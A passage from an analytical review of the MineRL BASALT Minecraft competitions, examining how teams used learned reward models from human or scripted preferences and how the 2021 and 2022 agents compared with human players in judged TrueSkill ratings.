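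The organisers' TrueSkill ratings also came from comparisons, but each rating applies to only one agent. A reward model computes its score from the clip, so it can score clips that nobody has judged. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual procedure as a loop: collect comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, and train the policy on the new rewards. Repeating the loop lets people mark down any behaviour the policy discovers that the model wrongly scores highly.

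### NotYourRL's agent

NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, built most of this loop. The team based its approach on a 2018 method by Borja Ibarz and colleagues that combined demonstrations with human preferences to train agents to play Atari games.

The agent chooses its actions with a Q-network, which, like obsidian's, estimates the total future reward for each action. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards

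r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the current step and the maximum is over the actions available in the next situation. NotYourRL used a variant called Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations. It begins with imitation, training the network to classify which action the demonstrator took. Afterwards the network learns from both the demonstrations and the agent's own play, and the program can give the demonstrations priority when it picks examples.

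The team also reduced the number of possible actions. It replaced free camera movement with fixed steps, removed sneaking and sprinting, and ruled out combinations that make no sense, such as walking forwards and backwards at once.

Q-learning needs a value for r, and this was the reward model's job. After the initial imitation, the program was to collect preferences between clips, train the reward model on them, train the Q-network on the resulting rewards, and let the agent play to produce new clips. But the team ran short of time and replaced the human judge with three rules:

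- A clip from a demonstration always beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent always beats a clip of random actions.
- A clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one, because players presumably earn most of the reward near the end.

NotYourRL's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted the Q-network it had trained by imitation alone. The approach as a whole still won the 2021 prize for creative research.

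### How a reward model can be accurate and useless

Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A network could label most pairs correctly by detecting differences in movement, even if it could not recognise a cave or a waterfall. For example, a person moves the mouse smoothly, while NotYourRL's agent turned in fixed steps. An agent may also walk into a tree for several seconds, which people rarely do.

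If a third of the pairs came from each rule, a model that could only recognise human-looking play and tell the agent from random actions would get the first two thirds right. Guessing on the rest would bring its accuracy to 2/3 + 1/6, or 83%. The published account does not give the actual mix, but an accuracy just over 80% is compatible with learning nothing about the tasks.

The rules could also rank the wrong clip higher. If one clip shows the agent pouring its water from a cliff and the other shows a demonstrator walking up a hill, the first rule favors the walk. Most of a waterfall demonstration is walking, so such pairs would be common once the agent had started to succeed. The third rule is more closely related to the task, since a FindCave demonstration usually ends in a cave. But when an agent wanders around and then falls into a pit, this rule ranks the pit above the wandering.

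A reward model that always scores the demonstrator higher than the agent is much like the second network in adversarial imitation. It rewards the agent for looking human, which imitation learning had already trained NotYourRL's agent to do. Shah and colleagues think real human judgements would most likely have made the reward model more useful. A person could prefer the agent's waterfall to the demonstrator's walk, or pick the better of two clumsy attempts by the agent, but a rule that always favours the demonstrator allows neither judgement.

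Members of KAIROS later tried the same rule on a simpler problem. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) trained agents to chop down trees in Minecraft, always starting in the same place and collecting at most four logs. They recorded 25 demonstrations and automatically labelled each demonstrated clip as preferred to the agent's. Because Minecraft can count logs, they could measure success exactly while hiding the count from the agent.

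During 800,000 steps of training, about 11 hours of play at normal speed, the agent with the reward model collected 149% more logs per episode than an agent that received the true reward but no demonstrations. In its best episode it collected all four logs, as the demonstrators always did, but the best of many episodes overstates how well it usually played. A simpler method, SQIL, collected about 14% more logs per episode on average than the agent with the reward model. SQIL skips the comparisons and gives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated step and 0 for every step by the agent.

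Each method had only one training run, so the 14% may be due to chance. Still, the result fits NotYourRL's experience. If the demonstrator's clip always wins, the comparisons show little more than which clip came from a person, and SQIL uses that information directly. Novoseller and colleagues suspect that their agent learned less steadily because its rewards kept changing as the reward model trained. They argue that a learned reward has more potential because it could give the agent credit for doing well, whereas SQIL always gives the agent a reward of 0.

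### KAIROS's preference-based IQ-Learning

In 2022, KAIROS dropped the scripts that had won the previous competition and entered an agent that learned from demonstrations and human comparisons. The team's algorithm, PIQL (Preference-Based IQ-Learning), combines VPT, a reward model and IQ-Learn, the algorithm that obsidian's agent used.

Throughout training, the agent attempted the task with its current policy, and people compared videos of these attempts. A small network on top of VPT learned a reward from their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. IQ-Learn also used these attempts, alongside the demonstrations.

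PIQL is an actor-critic method, in which one network, the critic, estimates Q and the policy learns to favour actions with a high Q. Milani and colleagues describe four terms in its training.

| Term | Applies to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Critic | Give high rewards to what the demonstrators did |
| Reinforcement learning | Critic | Make Q reflect the reward learned from comparisons |
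| Behavioural cloning | Policy | Keep the policy close to the demonstrators' actions |
| KL divergence | Policy | Limit how much the policy changes from one round to the next |

(KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.)

The two critic terms are closely related. With a learned reward r̂, the standard way to train a critic is to minimise the average of

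(Q(s, a) − r̂(s, a) − γV(s′))²

In IQ-Learn, Q(s, a) − γV(s′) is itself the reward for the step. The squared term therefore pulls IQ-Learn's reward towards the one that people's comparisons imply. The comparisons matter mainly when the two rewards disagree, and the critic is then a compromise that depends on the weight of each term. Milani and colleagues do not report these weights or the number of comparisons the team collected.

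PIQL's agent averaged -0.36, compared with -0.32 for the organisers' fine-tuned VPT baseline. It scored slightly higher than the baseline on the cave and house tasks, and lower on the waterfall and animal pen tasks. The 0.04 gap is too small to show that PIQL's agent was worse. We would expect about the same gap if the comparisons had made no difference, because both agents started from VPT and imitated the same demonstrations.

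The team's 2023 paper points to two likely difficulties. The first is that early comparisons in this kind of training are often between two bad attempts, so the answers reveal little about what a good one looks like. Novoseller and colleagues compared the agent with demonstrators instead for this reason. The second is the number of possible actions. The 2022 baseline's controls allowed 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements, or over a million combinations in all. The team found this too many to learn from its tree-chopping data, so it cut them to 24 button combinations and 9 camera movements, or 216 in all. An agent can chop trees without most of the buttons, but it needs many more of them to build a house.

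### KABasalt's reward-modelling pipeline

KABasalt also planned to train VPT with a reward model, in two stages. First, the agent would learn by imitation, and the reward model would learn preferences from the demonstrations. Then people would compare the agent's attempts to update the reward model, which reinforcement learning would use to improve the agent.

The team spent much of its effort making existing software work together. It used Imitation, a library of algorithms for learning from demonstrations and preferences, and Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library. Both require policies and reward models in a particular format, which VPT did not follow, so the team had to write compatible versions of VPT. Memory was probably one mismatch, because a simple policy turns one image into one action, while VPT also has to carry information about the last 128 frames from each step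 to the next.

The libraries were changing too. A participant in the 2021 competition could not run the organisers' baseline, and an organiser replied on AIcrowd's forum that updates to other software had broken it, guessing that the Imitation library was responsible. The baseline only did behavioural cloning, a much simpler job than KABasalt's.

Milani and colleagues name this integration as the team's main contribution. They say that KABasalt "aimed for" reward modelling, but they don't say how much of the pipeline the submitted agent had gone through. The agent's average score was -0.38. Like KAIROS's agent, it won a research prize, and the advisers who chose the winners generally favoured ambitious ideas even if the scores were low.

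### Later attempts in Minecraft and other games

The clearest later success comes from a much easier task. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play part of Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox. At the start of a match, players run across an island to one of three jump pads, which takes about ten seconds. The aim was to make the agent always choose one particular pad.

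After learning by imitation from 9,875 hours of human play, the agent reached a pad in 56% of episodes. Fine-tuning on 100 good examples for each of the three pads raised this to 89%, split fairly evenly among the pads. Jelley and colleagues then ranked the agent's own attempts, placing those that reached the preferred pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, they ranked faster attempts higher.

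A reward model built on the agent's own network needed only about 100 of these comparisons to predict over 90% of new ones correctly. Every clip came from the agent, so the model could not score well by recognising human play, as NotYourRL's could. Reinforcement learning with this reward then used about a day of play to teach the agent to go consistently to the left-hand pad.

The right-hand pad was harder. After the same amount of training, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. Half of its starting points were on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right-hand pad began there. It went from that side to the pad so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward. Jelley and colleagues therefore had the agent imitate the 20% of its own attempts that the reward model scored highest before starting reinforcement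 learning. It then learned to reach the right-hand pad reliably too.

A program, rather than a person, generated all of these comparisons from the pad that the agent reached, so the experiment tests the training method on a goal that someone could have written as a reward function. Jelley and colleagues do cite 2022 work by Josh Abramson and colleagues as showing that human feedback can improve imitation agents in a simulated 3D world.

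Preferences have also improved agents in Minecraft. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) started from GROOT and STEVE-1, two pretrained Minecraft policies that, unlike VPT, take a goal as input and convert it into a list of numbers. It adjusted these numbers and left the rest of the policy unchanged.

For each task, they let the agent make on the order of 100 attempts, sorted out the best and the worst, and changed the goal g to make the good attempts more likely and the bad ones less so. They did this without a separate reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, they replaced R(A) with

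β log( π(A | g) / π(A | g₀) )

where π(A | g) is the probability that the policy takes the actions in attempt A when its goal is g, g₀ is the goal before the adjustment, and β is a constant. An attempt thus scores highly if the new goal makes it more likely than the old one did.

Over 17 tasks, such as collecting dirt and crafting a table, this training improved GROOT's results by an average of 72.0% and STEVE-1's by 81.6%, relative to their original results. In unfamiliar worlds and starting conditions, the improvements were 73.8% for GROOT and 36.9% for STEVE-1. On one task, imitating only the good attempts cut the score from 42.0 to 18.2, while learning from both good and bad attempts raised it to 57.2. Adjusting the whole policy often improved results in familiar conditions but made them worse in new ones.

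The success has limits that matter for BASALT. Zhao and colleagues sorted the attempts using rewards from Minecraft, where available, instead of a human judge. Their only example of a goal that calls for subjective judgement is a climbing task. They also left out tasks on which the original policy never succeeded, and none of the tasks they used resembled building a house to suit a village.

Learning from preferences seems to have remained a minority approach in Minecraft. *Optimus-2* (2025) describes earlier Minecraft agents as trained mainly by reinforcement learning or behavioural cloning. In other games, AI models have taken over some of the comparing. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for the racing game, and the system trains an agent on each. A video model compares the agents in pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula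 ranks them. A person comments on the best one, and the language model uses the comments to write better reward functions. This takes much less human time than judging every pair, but it relies on the video model to recognise good driving.

### Why preferences did not help in BASALT

NotYourRL's rules could produce as many labels as the team wanted, but those labels contained too little information about the tasks. The underlying cause was a lack of time, which led the team to choose the rules, but a longer run with the same rules would probably not have helped much.

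For the 2022 teams, limited computing time is a strong candidate explanation. Jelley and colleagues used 9,600 episodes to teach an agent a ten-second run. BASALT's four-day limit left one day per task if a team divided the time equally. At the speed of the 2022 demonstrators, an agent could search for a cave about 1,440 times in a day or build about 220 houses. A team could have run the game faster than normal or run several copies at once, but its one old graphics card also had to run and train VPT. Software problems made this worse by using up the weeks in which a team could have tested its method, and they are the best-documented explanation for KABasalt.

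It is harder to say whether ten hours of human feedback was enough. Jelley and colleagues estimate that people could make 100 comparisons of their short clips in less than an hour. At that rate, ten hours would give at least 250 comparisons for each BASALT task. At the pace of the 2022 judges, who watched whole attempts, ten hours would give only about 28 per task. But a clip showing a few seconds of someone placing blocks may not show whether a house is any good. A team could probably have collected enough comparisons for FindCave, but perhaps not for the house task.

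Comparisons can only favour things the agent already does at least occasionally. If an agent never closes a fence, people have no closed pen to prefer. They can still choose the attempt with more fences in a row, so the agent could improve in stages, but each stage takes more comparisons and more training. In this respect, BASALT's building tasks were about the least suited to this method. FindCave was more promising because the baseline already explored reasonably well, yet KAIROS's agent was only 0.08 ahead of the baseline and KABasalt's was 0.14 behind.

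The results are therefore weak evidence of how well human preferences would work with more time and better software. Before the 2022 competition, AIcrowd's *Community Contribution Prize* invited "novel negative results", such as evidence that human corrections do not help. Neither entry provides such evidence, because Milani and colleagues do not report testing either agent both with and without its preference training.

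## How the 2021 winner compared with human demonstrators

The 2021 leaderboard has no human entry, so it doesn't show how close any agent came to playing like a person. The only figures on this come from KAIROS, the winning team. Goecks and colleagues had judges compare their agent with the demonstrators. (Team member Watkins prints the same results in his thesis, but they come from the same study.)

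### How the team ran the comparison

The judges compared four kinds of player:

- **The winning agent** used a trained network to walk around, an image classifier to recognise its surroundings, and scripts for the rest.
- **The random explorer** was the same agent, except that it chose its movements and camera turns at random when exploring. Goecks and colleagues call it "engineered", although it still used the trained classifier.
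- **The cloned agent** learned everything from the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
- **The demonstrators** appeared in recordings that the team picked at random from the organisers' dataset.

The team collected ten videos of each kind of player on each task, 160 in all. For each comparison, a website picked a task and two videos at random, and a judge said which player had completed the task better, which had been faster, and which had behaved more like a human. Judges could also answer "None" to any question, which the team counted as a draw. Seven judges made 268 comparisons, and the team turned their answers into TrueSkill ratings.

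The study is small, with about 67 comparisons per task. Four kinds of player make six pairings, so each pairing had only about 11 comparisons per task. Shah and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons for the official ranking.

The official matches also showed both agents in the same world, while KAIROS took the human videos from an existing dataset and does not mention matching the worlds. A judge might therefore have compared a demonstrator who started beside a cave with an agent that started far from one. With only ten videos per player, a few lucky starts could noticeably change a rating.

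Goecks and colleagues also ran the study themselves, and they do not say how they found the judges or whether any judge knew which agent was the team's. The organisers had used paid contractors with no stake in the result.

### The overall gap

The table gives each player's rating, averaged over the four tasks.

| Question | Cloned agent | Random explorer | Winning agent | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
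| Best at the task | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |
| Fastest | 19.42 | 26.92 | 27.59 | 28.36 |
| Most human-like | 20.09 | 26.02 | 26.94 | 36.41 |

The human demonstrators came first on all three questions. On the main question, they were 7.07 points ahead of the winning agent, which was only 5.19 points ahead of the cloned agent.

The TrueSkill formula converts this gap into a chance of winning. KAIROS used a free Python package that implements the rating system of Herbrich and colleagues. Goecks and colleagues do not state their settings, but the ratings are centred near 25, the package's default starting value, so the team probably kept the defaults. In that case β, the random variation in a player's performance, is 25/6, or about 4.17. The uncertainties of the two ratings are 1.40 and 1.85, so

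c = √(2 × 4.17² + 1.40² + 1.85²) ≈ 6.33

and the chance that the judge prefers the demonstrator is Φ(7.07 / 6.33), or about 87%.

This calculation leaves out draws. With the package's default draw setting, the demonstrator would win about 84% of matches, draw 5% and lose 11%. Draws may have been more common, since judges comparing the cloned agent with the random explorer in FindCave answered "None" to the main question 44% of the time.

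Goecks and colleagues also give this gap as a percentage, writing that their agent's rating was 21.7% lower than the demonstrators'. This number has no clear meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If every player had started at 50 instead of 25 and nothing else had changed, the demonstrators' rating would have been 57.56 and the agent's 50.49, which is 12% lower. If they had started at 0, the agent's rating would have been 94% lower. The judges' answers and the chance of winning would be the same in all three cases. The team's other percentages, such as the agent's 25.6% lead over the cloned agent, have the same problem.

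### The gap on each task

The results varied widely between tasks, which the overall figure does not show. The table below gives the ratings for the main question, with their uncertainties. The last column gives the demonstrators' chance of beating the winning agent, calculated as above.

| Task | Cloned agent | Random explorer | Winning agent | Demonstrators | Demonstrator wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
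| FindCave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 | 89% |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 | 37% |
| AnimalPen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 | 88% |
| House | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 | 99% |

The demonstrator's chance on a randomly chosen task is the average of these four figures, about 78%. It rises to 92% if we leave out the waterfall task.

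The gap is largest on the house task. The agent was replaying a person's recorded building actions, but the judges still rated it 15 points below people. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because it is hard to estimate how far ahead a player is when that player wins nearly every match.

In FindCave, the three agents' ratings are within a point of each other, and the demonstrators are almost eight points ahead. This fits the organisers' remark that even the best 2021 agents found caves far less reliably than people. The ratings don't measure reliability, since an agent can lose a match by taking longer to find its cave. But according to Goecks and colleagues, judges chose "None" when neither player had solved the task. They did so in 44% of the matches between the cloned agent and the random explorer, which suggests that neither agent found a cave in those matches.

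The study included no other team's agent. On the official leaderboard, obsidian was well ahead of KAIROS at finding caves, and NotYourRL was well ahead of it at penning animals, so each may have come closer to the demonstrators' performance on that task.

### Why the agent beat people at making waterfalls

MakeWaterfall is the only task on which the judges rated the winning agent above the demonstrators for best performance. The agent led by 2.14 points, with an uncertainty of about 2.1 on the difference, so there is roughly an 84% chance that the lead is real. In direct matches the judges preferred the agent 70% of the time, or about seven times in about ten matches. If the two were equally good and every match had a winner, the agent would still win seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time.

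The agent's lead on speed is much clearer. It was 10 points ahead, about four times the uncertainty of the difference, and the judges called it faster in 90% of direct matches. Goecks and colleagues explain that people took longer to look for the best place for the waterfall and to end the episode. Being faster is a doubtful advantage here, because looking for a good spot is part of making a beautiful waterfall.

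The agent's success may be due more to weak human recordings than to the agent's own skill. The demonstrators were not experts whom the team had asked to do their best, and the 2021 dataset included failed attempts. Goecks and colleagues attribute the waterfall result to people who were "not always able or willing" to follow the instructions. The random explorer, which wandered until the classifier detected a mountain top, was rated only 1.23 points below the demonstrators. People who know Minecraft should do much better than that if they are trying, so several of the ten human videos were probably poor.

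The judges may also have liked the agent's waterfalls because its script made them higher and ended by taking a picture. A demonstrator who forgot the picture could easily lose to the agent. The study doesn't show how the agent would have compared with people who completed the task, because the team did not remove failed recordings before choosing the videos.

Failed recordings also lower the human ratings on the other tasks, so the gaps there are probably smaller than they would be against competent players who were trying to succeed.

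### Speed and human-like behaviour

Goecks and colleagues compare their agent with the demonstrators on twelve measures, one for each question on each task, and report that the agent did better on four. Three of those four are the waterfall measures. On one of these, human-like behaviour, the agent and the demonstrators practically tied, with scores of 26.91 and 26.48.

The fourth is speed in building the animal pen, on which the agent's rating was 29.93 and the demonstrators' 28.59. This lead is smaller than its uncertainty, and Goecks and colleagues write that people always did better than the agent in direct comparisons, except at making waterfalls. An agent can lose most of its matches with demonstrators and still get a higher rating if it does better than they do against the other players. The agent therefore clearly beat people only in the speed of making a waterfall.

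KAIROS won the prize for the most human-like agent based only on comparisons with other agents, and the judges in this study could usually tell its agent from a person. The agent's overall rating for human-like behaviour was 9.47 points below the demonstrators', so a demonstrator would have about a 93% chance of seeming more human in a match between the two.

The cloned agent did worst on this question, even though it had learned only by copying people. Goecks and colleagues think this is because it lacked the script that got the other two agents out of water. A judge who sees an agent stuck in a lake will not take it for a human, even if it walks like one most of the time.

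### What the trained navigation network added

The winning agent and the random explorer differed only in how they explored, so comparing them tests whether the navigation network helped. The winning agent scored 3.37 points higher on the waterfall, 2.93 higher on the animal pen and 0.85 higher in FindCave, but 2.00 points lower on the house. Each difference has an uncertainty of about 2 points, so none is conclusive.

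Averaged over the four tasks, the winning agent was 1.28 points ahead. Goecks and colleagues give uncertainties of 1.40 and 1.46 for the overall ratings, which are the averages of the four task uncertainties. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the true uncertainty in each overall rating is about half as large. In that case, the chance that the network helped overall is roughly 90%. In a single match, the network would raise the agent's chance of winning only from 50% to about 58%.

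The network's benefit on the waterfall task makes sense, since an agent that moves at random will rarely climb a mountain. The small difference in FindCave is more surprising, because that task is mostly exploration.

On the house task, the random explorer was rated higher on all three questions, including which player was more human-like. Goecks and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it may be due to chance. But the team trained a separate navigation network for each task, and people in the house recordings presumably spent much of their time moving around a building site, so a network that copied them might have been worse at finding a site than an explorer that moved at random.

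The study provides less evidence about the agent's other parts, because both versions had the classifier, the scripts and the position estimate, while the cloned agent had none of them. The team did not, for example, test an agent that lacked only the classifier, so the results do not show how much the human-labelled images contributed compared with the hand-written code.

### How the agents compared with behavioural cloning

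Goecks and colleagues conclude that their hybrid approaches, including the random explorer, beat behavioural cloning on all twelve measures. Their table supports this only for the winning agent. In FindCave, the random explorer scored slightly lower than the cloned agent on best performance (24.29 against 24.32) and speed (24.16 against 24.65).

These differences are far too small to show that the cloned agent was better. In their direct matches, the judges preferred the random explorer slightly more often, by 33% to 22%, which probably means three wins to two, with four draws. The two agents were about equally good at finding caves, and the winning agent was not clearly better than either.

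The official results give a partial check on the team's judges, if the team's cloned agent was similar to the organisers' baseline. In both sets of results, KAIROS's agent had by far its largest lead over behavioural cloning on the waterfall and was about level with it in FindCave. But the contractors also saw little difference between the two agents on the animal pen (0.15 against -0.04) and the house (-0.06 against -0.12), whereas the team's judges put the winning agent about four points ahead on both. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the cloned agents may not have been the same. The team's judges may also have been more generous to its agent than the contractors were, in which case the demonstrators' real lead on these tasks was larger than the team's ratings show.

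## How far the 2022 agents fell short of two expert players

In 2022, the organisers added two human players to the official ranking. The judges compared them with the agents in the same worlds. KAIROS's small study of its own 2021 agent does not seem to have matched the worlds in this way. The web page called everyone "left player" or "right player", so the labels did not reveal who was human. Both people scored above every agent on all four tasks. They averaged 2.43 and 2.17, while GoUp, the winning team, averaged 0.73.

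### The two people and the random agent

The leaderboard lists the two people as Human1 and Human2. Both were competition organisers who co-wrote *BEDD*, and they recorded themselves doing each task in the test worlds. The 2022 retrospective gives ten worlds per task, but *BEDD* lists eleven. The organisers also recorded an agent that chose its actions at random. Milani and colleagues describe the people as an upper bound on performance and the random agent as a lower bound.

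Neither the two organisers nor the random agent sets a strict bound on performance. A keen Minecraft builder could probably make a better house than either organiser, and an agent that demolished the village could do worse than one that pressed buttons at random. But the organisers were a demanding standard, because they knew the tasks well, presumably including what the judges would look for, and had good reason to try, unlike some of the demonstrators in KAIROS's study.

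The size of the gap also depends on which of the two players we compare the agents with. Human2 scored about half a point higher than Human1 on FindCave and MakeWaterfall. The last column of the table below uses the lower-scoring player on each task, so it gives the smaller of the two possible gaps.

### The gap on each task

| Task | Human1 | Human2 | Best agent | Baseline | Random agent | Gap |
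|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.56 (UniTeam) | -0.43 | -1.80 | 1.38 |
| MakeWaterfall | 1.94 | 2.42 | 1.21 (GoUp) | -0.23 | -1.29 | 0.73 |
| AnimalPen | 2.52 | 2.46 | 0.28 (GoUp) | -0.19 | -1.14 | 2.18 |
| House | 2.28 | 2.34 | 1.11 (GoUp) | -0.42 | -1.16 | 1.17 |
| Average | 2.17 | 2.43 | 0.73 (GoUp) | -0.32 | -1.35 | 1.44 |

The scores are normalised, so one point is roughly one standard deviation among the entries on that task. On average, GoUp scored 1.05 points above the organisers' fine-tuned VPT baseline, and the baseline scored 1.03 above the random agent. Human1 scored 1.44 above GoUp, a larger gap than either of these.

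The agents came closest to people on the waterfall task. GoUp scored 0.73 below Human1, who scored 0.48 below Human2, so the gap between the agent and a person was not much larger than the gap between the two people. On the animal pen task, the two people were practically tied, and the best agent scored more than two points below them.

The judges saw few direct matches between GoUp and a person. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues count 394 comparisons across the four tasks among six players: the two people, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. Six players make fifteen pairings, so if the matches were evenly spread, judges compared GoUp with Human1 six or seven times on each task. The ratings also use indirect evidence, such as each player's results against the other teams, and the average entry played about 90 matches per task. The second decimal place of these gaps means little,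 but luck is unlikely to explain why the two people finished first and second on every task.

### Why the scores do not measure a share of human ability

Ratios of these scores don't measure relative ability, because this scale, like the one in KAIROS's study, has an arbitrary zero point. Dividing 0.73 by 2.17 would make GoUp's agent about a third as good as a person, but the same calculation would give the baseline minus 15% of human ability.

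We could avoid this by setting the random agent at 0% and the lower-rated person at 100%, which would put GoUp's average at 59%. That still wouldn't mean the agent could do 59% of what a person can, because the ratings depend on who wins, not on how much each player achieves. For example, an agent might find a cave in nine worlds out of ten, while a person finds one in all ten and always gets there first. The judges would probably prefer the person every time, just as they would if the agent had never found a cave.

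The normalisation also limits how large the gap can look. If two people are far ahead and the other 15 entries are all tied, the people's normalised score is

√(15/2) ≈ 2.74

however far ahead they are. If their lead in TrueSkill points doubled, the standard deviation would double too, and the score would stay the same. On the animal pen, the two people averaged 2.49, which is already close to this limit. The agents' scores were bunched together far below them, so the table can't show how much better the people really were.

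Each task has its own unit, so we can't conclude that the gap in skill is three times as large on the pen as on the waterfall. The order of the tasks is more reliable. On a scale from the random agent (0%) to the lower-rated person (100%), the best agent is at 77% on the waterfall, 66% on the house, 63% on FindCave and 39% on the pen. This is the same order as in the table, although the house and FindCave are too close to separate.

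### Why penning animals is so hard

The organisers meant the house to be the hardest task, yet the best agent was much further behind people on the pen. To pen two cows, a player has to:

1. find a suitable site next to a village house;
2. build a closed ring of fences with a gate in it;
3. find two cows;
4. hold wheat so that they follow, and lead them back;
5. get them through the gate and keep them inside;
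6. end the episode.

Each step depends on the ones before it. An agent that managed each step 80% of the time would complete all six only 26% of the time, while a person who managed each step 99% of the time would succeed in 94% of attempts. Building a house also takes many steps, and Milani and colleagues mention the large number of subtasks in both village tasks. But a house still looks like a house if a block is missing, while animals can escape from a pen through a single gap in the fence. A pen with a four-by-four-block interior needs 20 pieces around it, including the gate. An agent that placed each piece correctly 98% of the time would fully enclose the pen in only about two out of three attempts.

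The animals, unlike the fence, also move by themselves. A cow may get stuck behind a house on the way back or walk out of the open gate. Luring can also bring in the wrong animals, because cows and sheep both follow wheat. An agent that leads two cows past a flock of sheep may end up with sheep in the pen too, and it has to notice them before it can remove them.

Some snowy villages have no animals nearby, but the organisers promised to choose test worlds with suitable animals close to the village, so a shortage of animals does not explain the low scores. There was also enough time, at least for the demonstrators, who on average needed less than half of what the rules allowed.

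The judges' written explanations also suggest that many attempts went badly. Milani and colleagues used a program to sort the explanations by tone. It classed 32% of those for the animal pen as negative, the highest share of any task, compared with 14% for FindCave. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges may have found faults in both players on the harder tasks.

### What the judges' detailed answers add

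Besides choosing the better player, the judges answered several specific questions about each match.

| Task | About each player separately | Comparing the two players |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Found and entered a cave | Speed of finding it, efficient movement, searching new areas, choosing likely areas, noticing caves, realising it was in one, seeming human |
| MakeWaterfall | Made a waterfall; ended while looking at it | Efficient movement, location, picture, seeming human |
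| AnimalPen | Harmed the village; enclosed a space; at least two animals of one kind; no other kinds; had a gate; next to a house | Location, searching for animals, penning them, seeming human |
| House | Harmed the village | Location, looking like a house, avoiding stray blocks, suitable blocks, matching the style, looks, seeming human |

These 32 questions and the overall verdict account for all 27,905 answers in the dataset. The questions in the middle column are the closest the competition came to measuring success rates, because they cover what each player achieved rather than who did better.

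Milani and colleagues report that no machine learning agent outperformed the human players on any of these questions. Their charts compare the players only with GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent, so the finding does not directly cover the other teams.

On the waterfall task, GoUp's agent came fairly close to people in how often it made a waterfall, which a program could check. It did much worse on everything else, including choosing a good location and taking a good picture, so its small gap with people on this task overstates how well it did.

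The judges seem to have cared a lot about that part, since GoUp was only 0.73 behind Human1 overall despite its poor views. In one house match, a judge likewise preferred a player who had built a house, despite complaining that it was made of the wrong kind of block. When most agents fail to finish, completing the task is enough to win most matches. If more agents had finished, the quality of their work would probably have mattered more, and the gap between GoUp and the human players might have been wider.

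In FindCave, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at searching and at heading for places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find them. Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector limited its performance. A better detector might have improved the agent considerably without changing how it moved, although UniTeam's agent scored higher without one.

The random agent's scores can be used to check the judges. Milani and colleagues advise that it should score poorly on every question except the one about harm to the village. An agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to damage much, so a good score for harmlessness means little unless the agent also makes progress on the task. An agent that digs up a farm to make room for its pen may be closer to completing the task than one that does nothing.

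The tone of the judges' explanations is a much weaker measure. The program classed 92% of the explanations as positive when the match included one of the human players, 74% when it included GoUp, 66% for UniTeam, 65% for the baseline and 63% for the random agent. The difference between GoUp and the random agent is not statistically significant after correcting for the fifteen pairs tested, although GoUp's rating was far higher. One likely reason is that each explanation describes a whole match, so when a judge praises the player who beat the random agent, the program counts the explanation as positive for the random agent too.

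The answers about fine details may also be less reliable for the house than for the other tasks. A house-building attempt can last twelve minutes, but the judges took a little over six minutes on average to watch both videos, answer all the questions and write an explanation. Unless the videos were short or sped up, some judges must have skipped parts. They could still see whether there was a house at the end, but they could easily have missed earlier damage to the village.

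### The demonstrators as a second yardstick

The agents can also be compared with the players in the recordings that teams used for training. The organisers hired 20 contractors to make most of these recordings. The job advertisement did not require Minecraft experience, but Milani and colleagues report that people without it did not stay in the job, and all the contractors had already worked on other Minecraft datasets. They were practised players, though they had less at stake than the two organisers in the ranking.

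| Task | Average time | Share of the time limit | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 60 seconds | 33% | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 84 seconds | 28% | 98% |
| AnimalPen | 119 seconds | 40% | 95% |
| House | 391 seconds | 54% | 92% |

The dataset counts every episode in the last column as a success, however well the player did the task, so a player who ends the episode in front of an ugly house still succeeds. The same rule would be useless for judging agents, because an agent that pressed Escape immediately would succeed every time.

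Some errors instead lower the success rate, because episodes count as failures although the player had done most of what the task required. In 67 FindCave episodes, one player found a cave but kept exploring to look for others. In at least one waterfall episode, the player finished and then stared at the result for three minutes until time ran out. Counting the 67 cave episodes as successes would only raise the FindCave figure from 93% to about 94%. Milani and colleagues did not check every recording by hand, and they say that the dataset may contain other oddities.

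In the recordings, players clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, around 180 times per house and 20 to 40 times per waterfall or pen. An agent that never clicks it cannot have built anything, so a team could use the count to spot obvious failures without watching every video. Milani and colleagues suggest using such counts to monitor training, but warn against training an agent to match them. As with reward functions, an agent could easily learn to click 180 times without building a house.

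The published results do not include comparable averages for the agents, such as how long they took or how many blocks they placed. The demonstrators therefore show what practised people can do in the time available, but not by how much the agents fell short.

### Whether anyone has measured the gap again

No one appears to have remeasured the gap since the judges finished in January 2023. When Milani and colleagues presented their dataset again at a workshop in 2024, they still said it contained just over 3,000 human evaluations.

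The closest thing to a follow-up is UniTeam's retests of its own agent in FindCave, where it succeeded 40% and 43.3% of the time. These rates are not comparable with the demonstrators' 93% because the worlds and the definition of success were different, and Malato and colleagues did not test any people. Their 2024 paper includes the two human players in a table, but the table repeats the scores from the 2022 competition.

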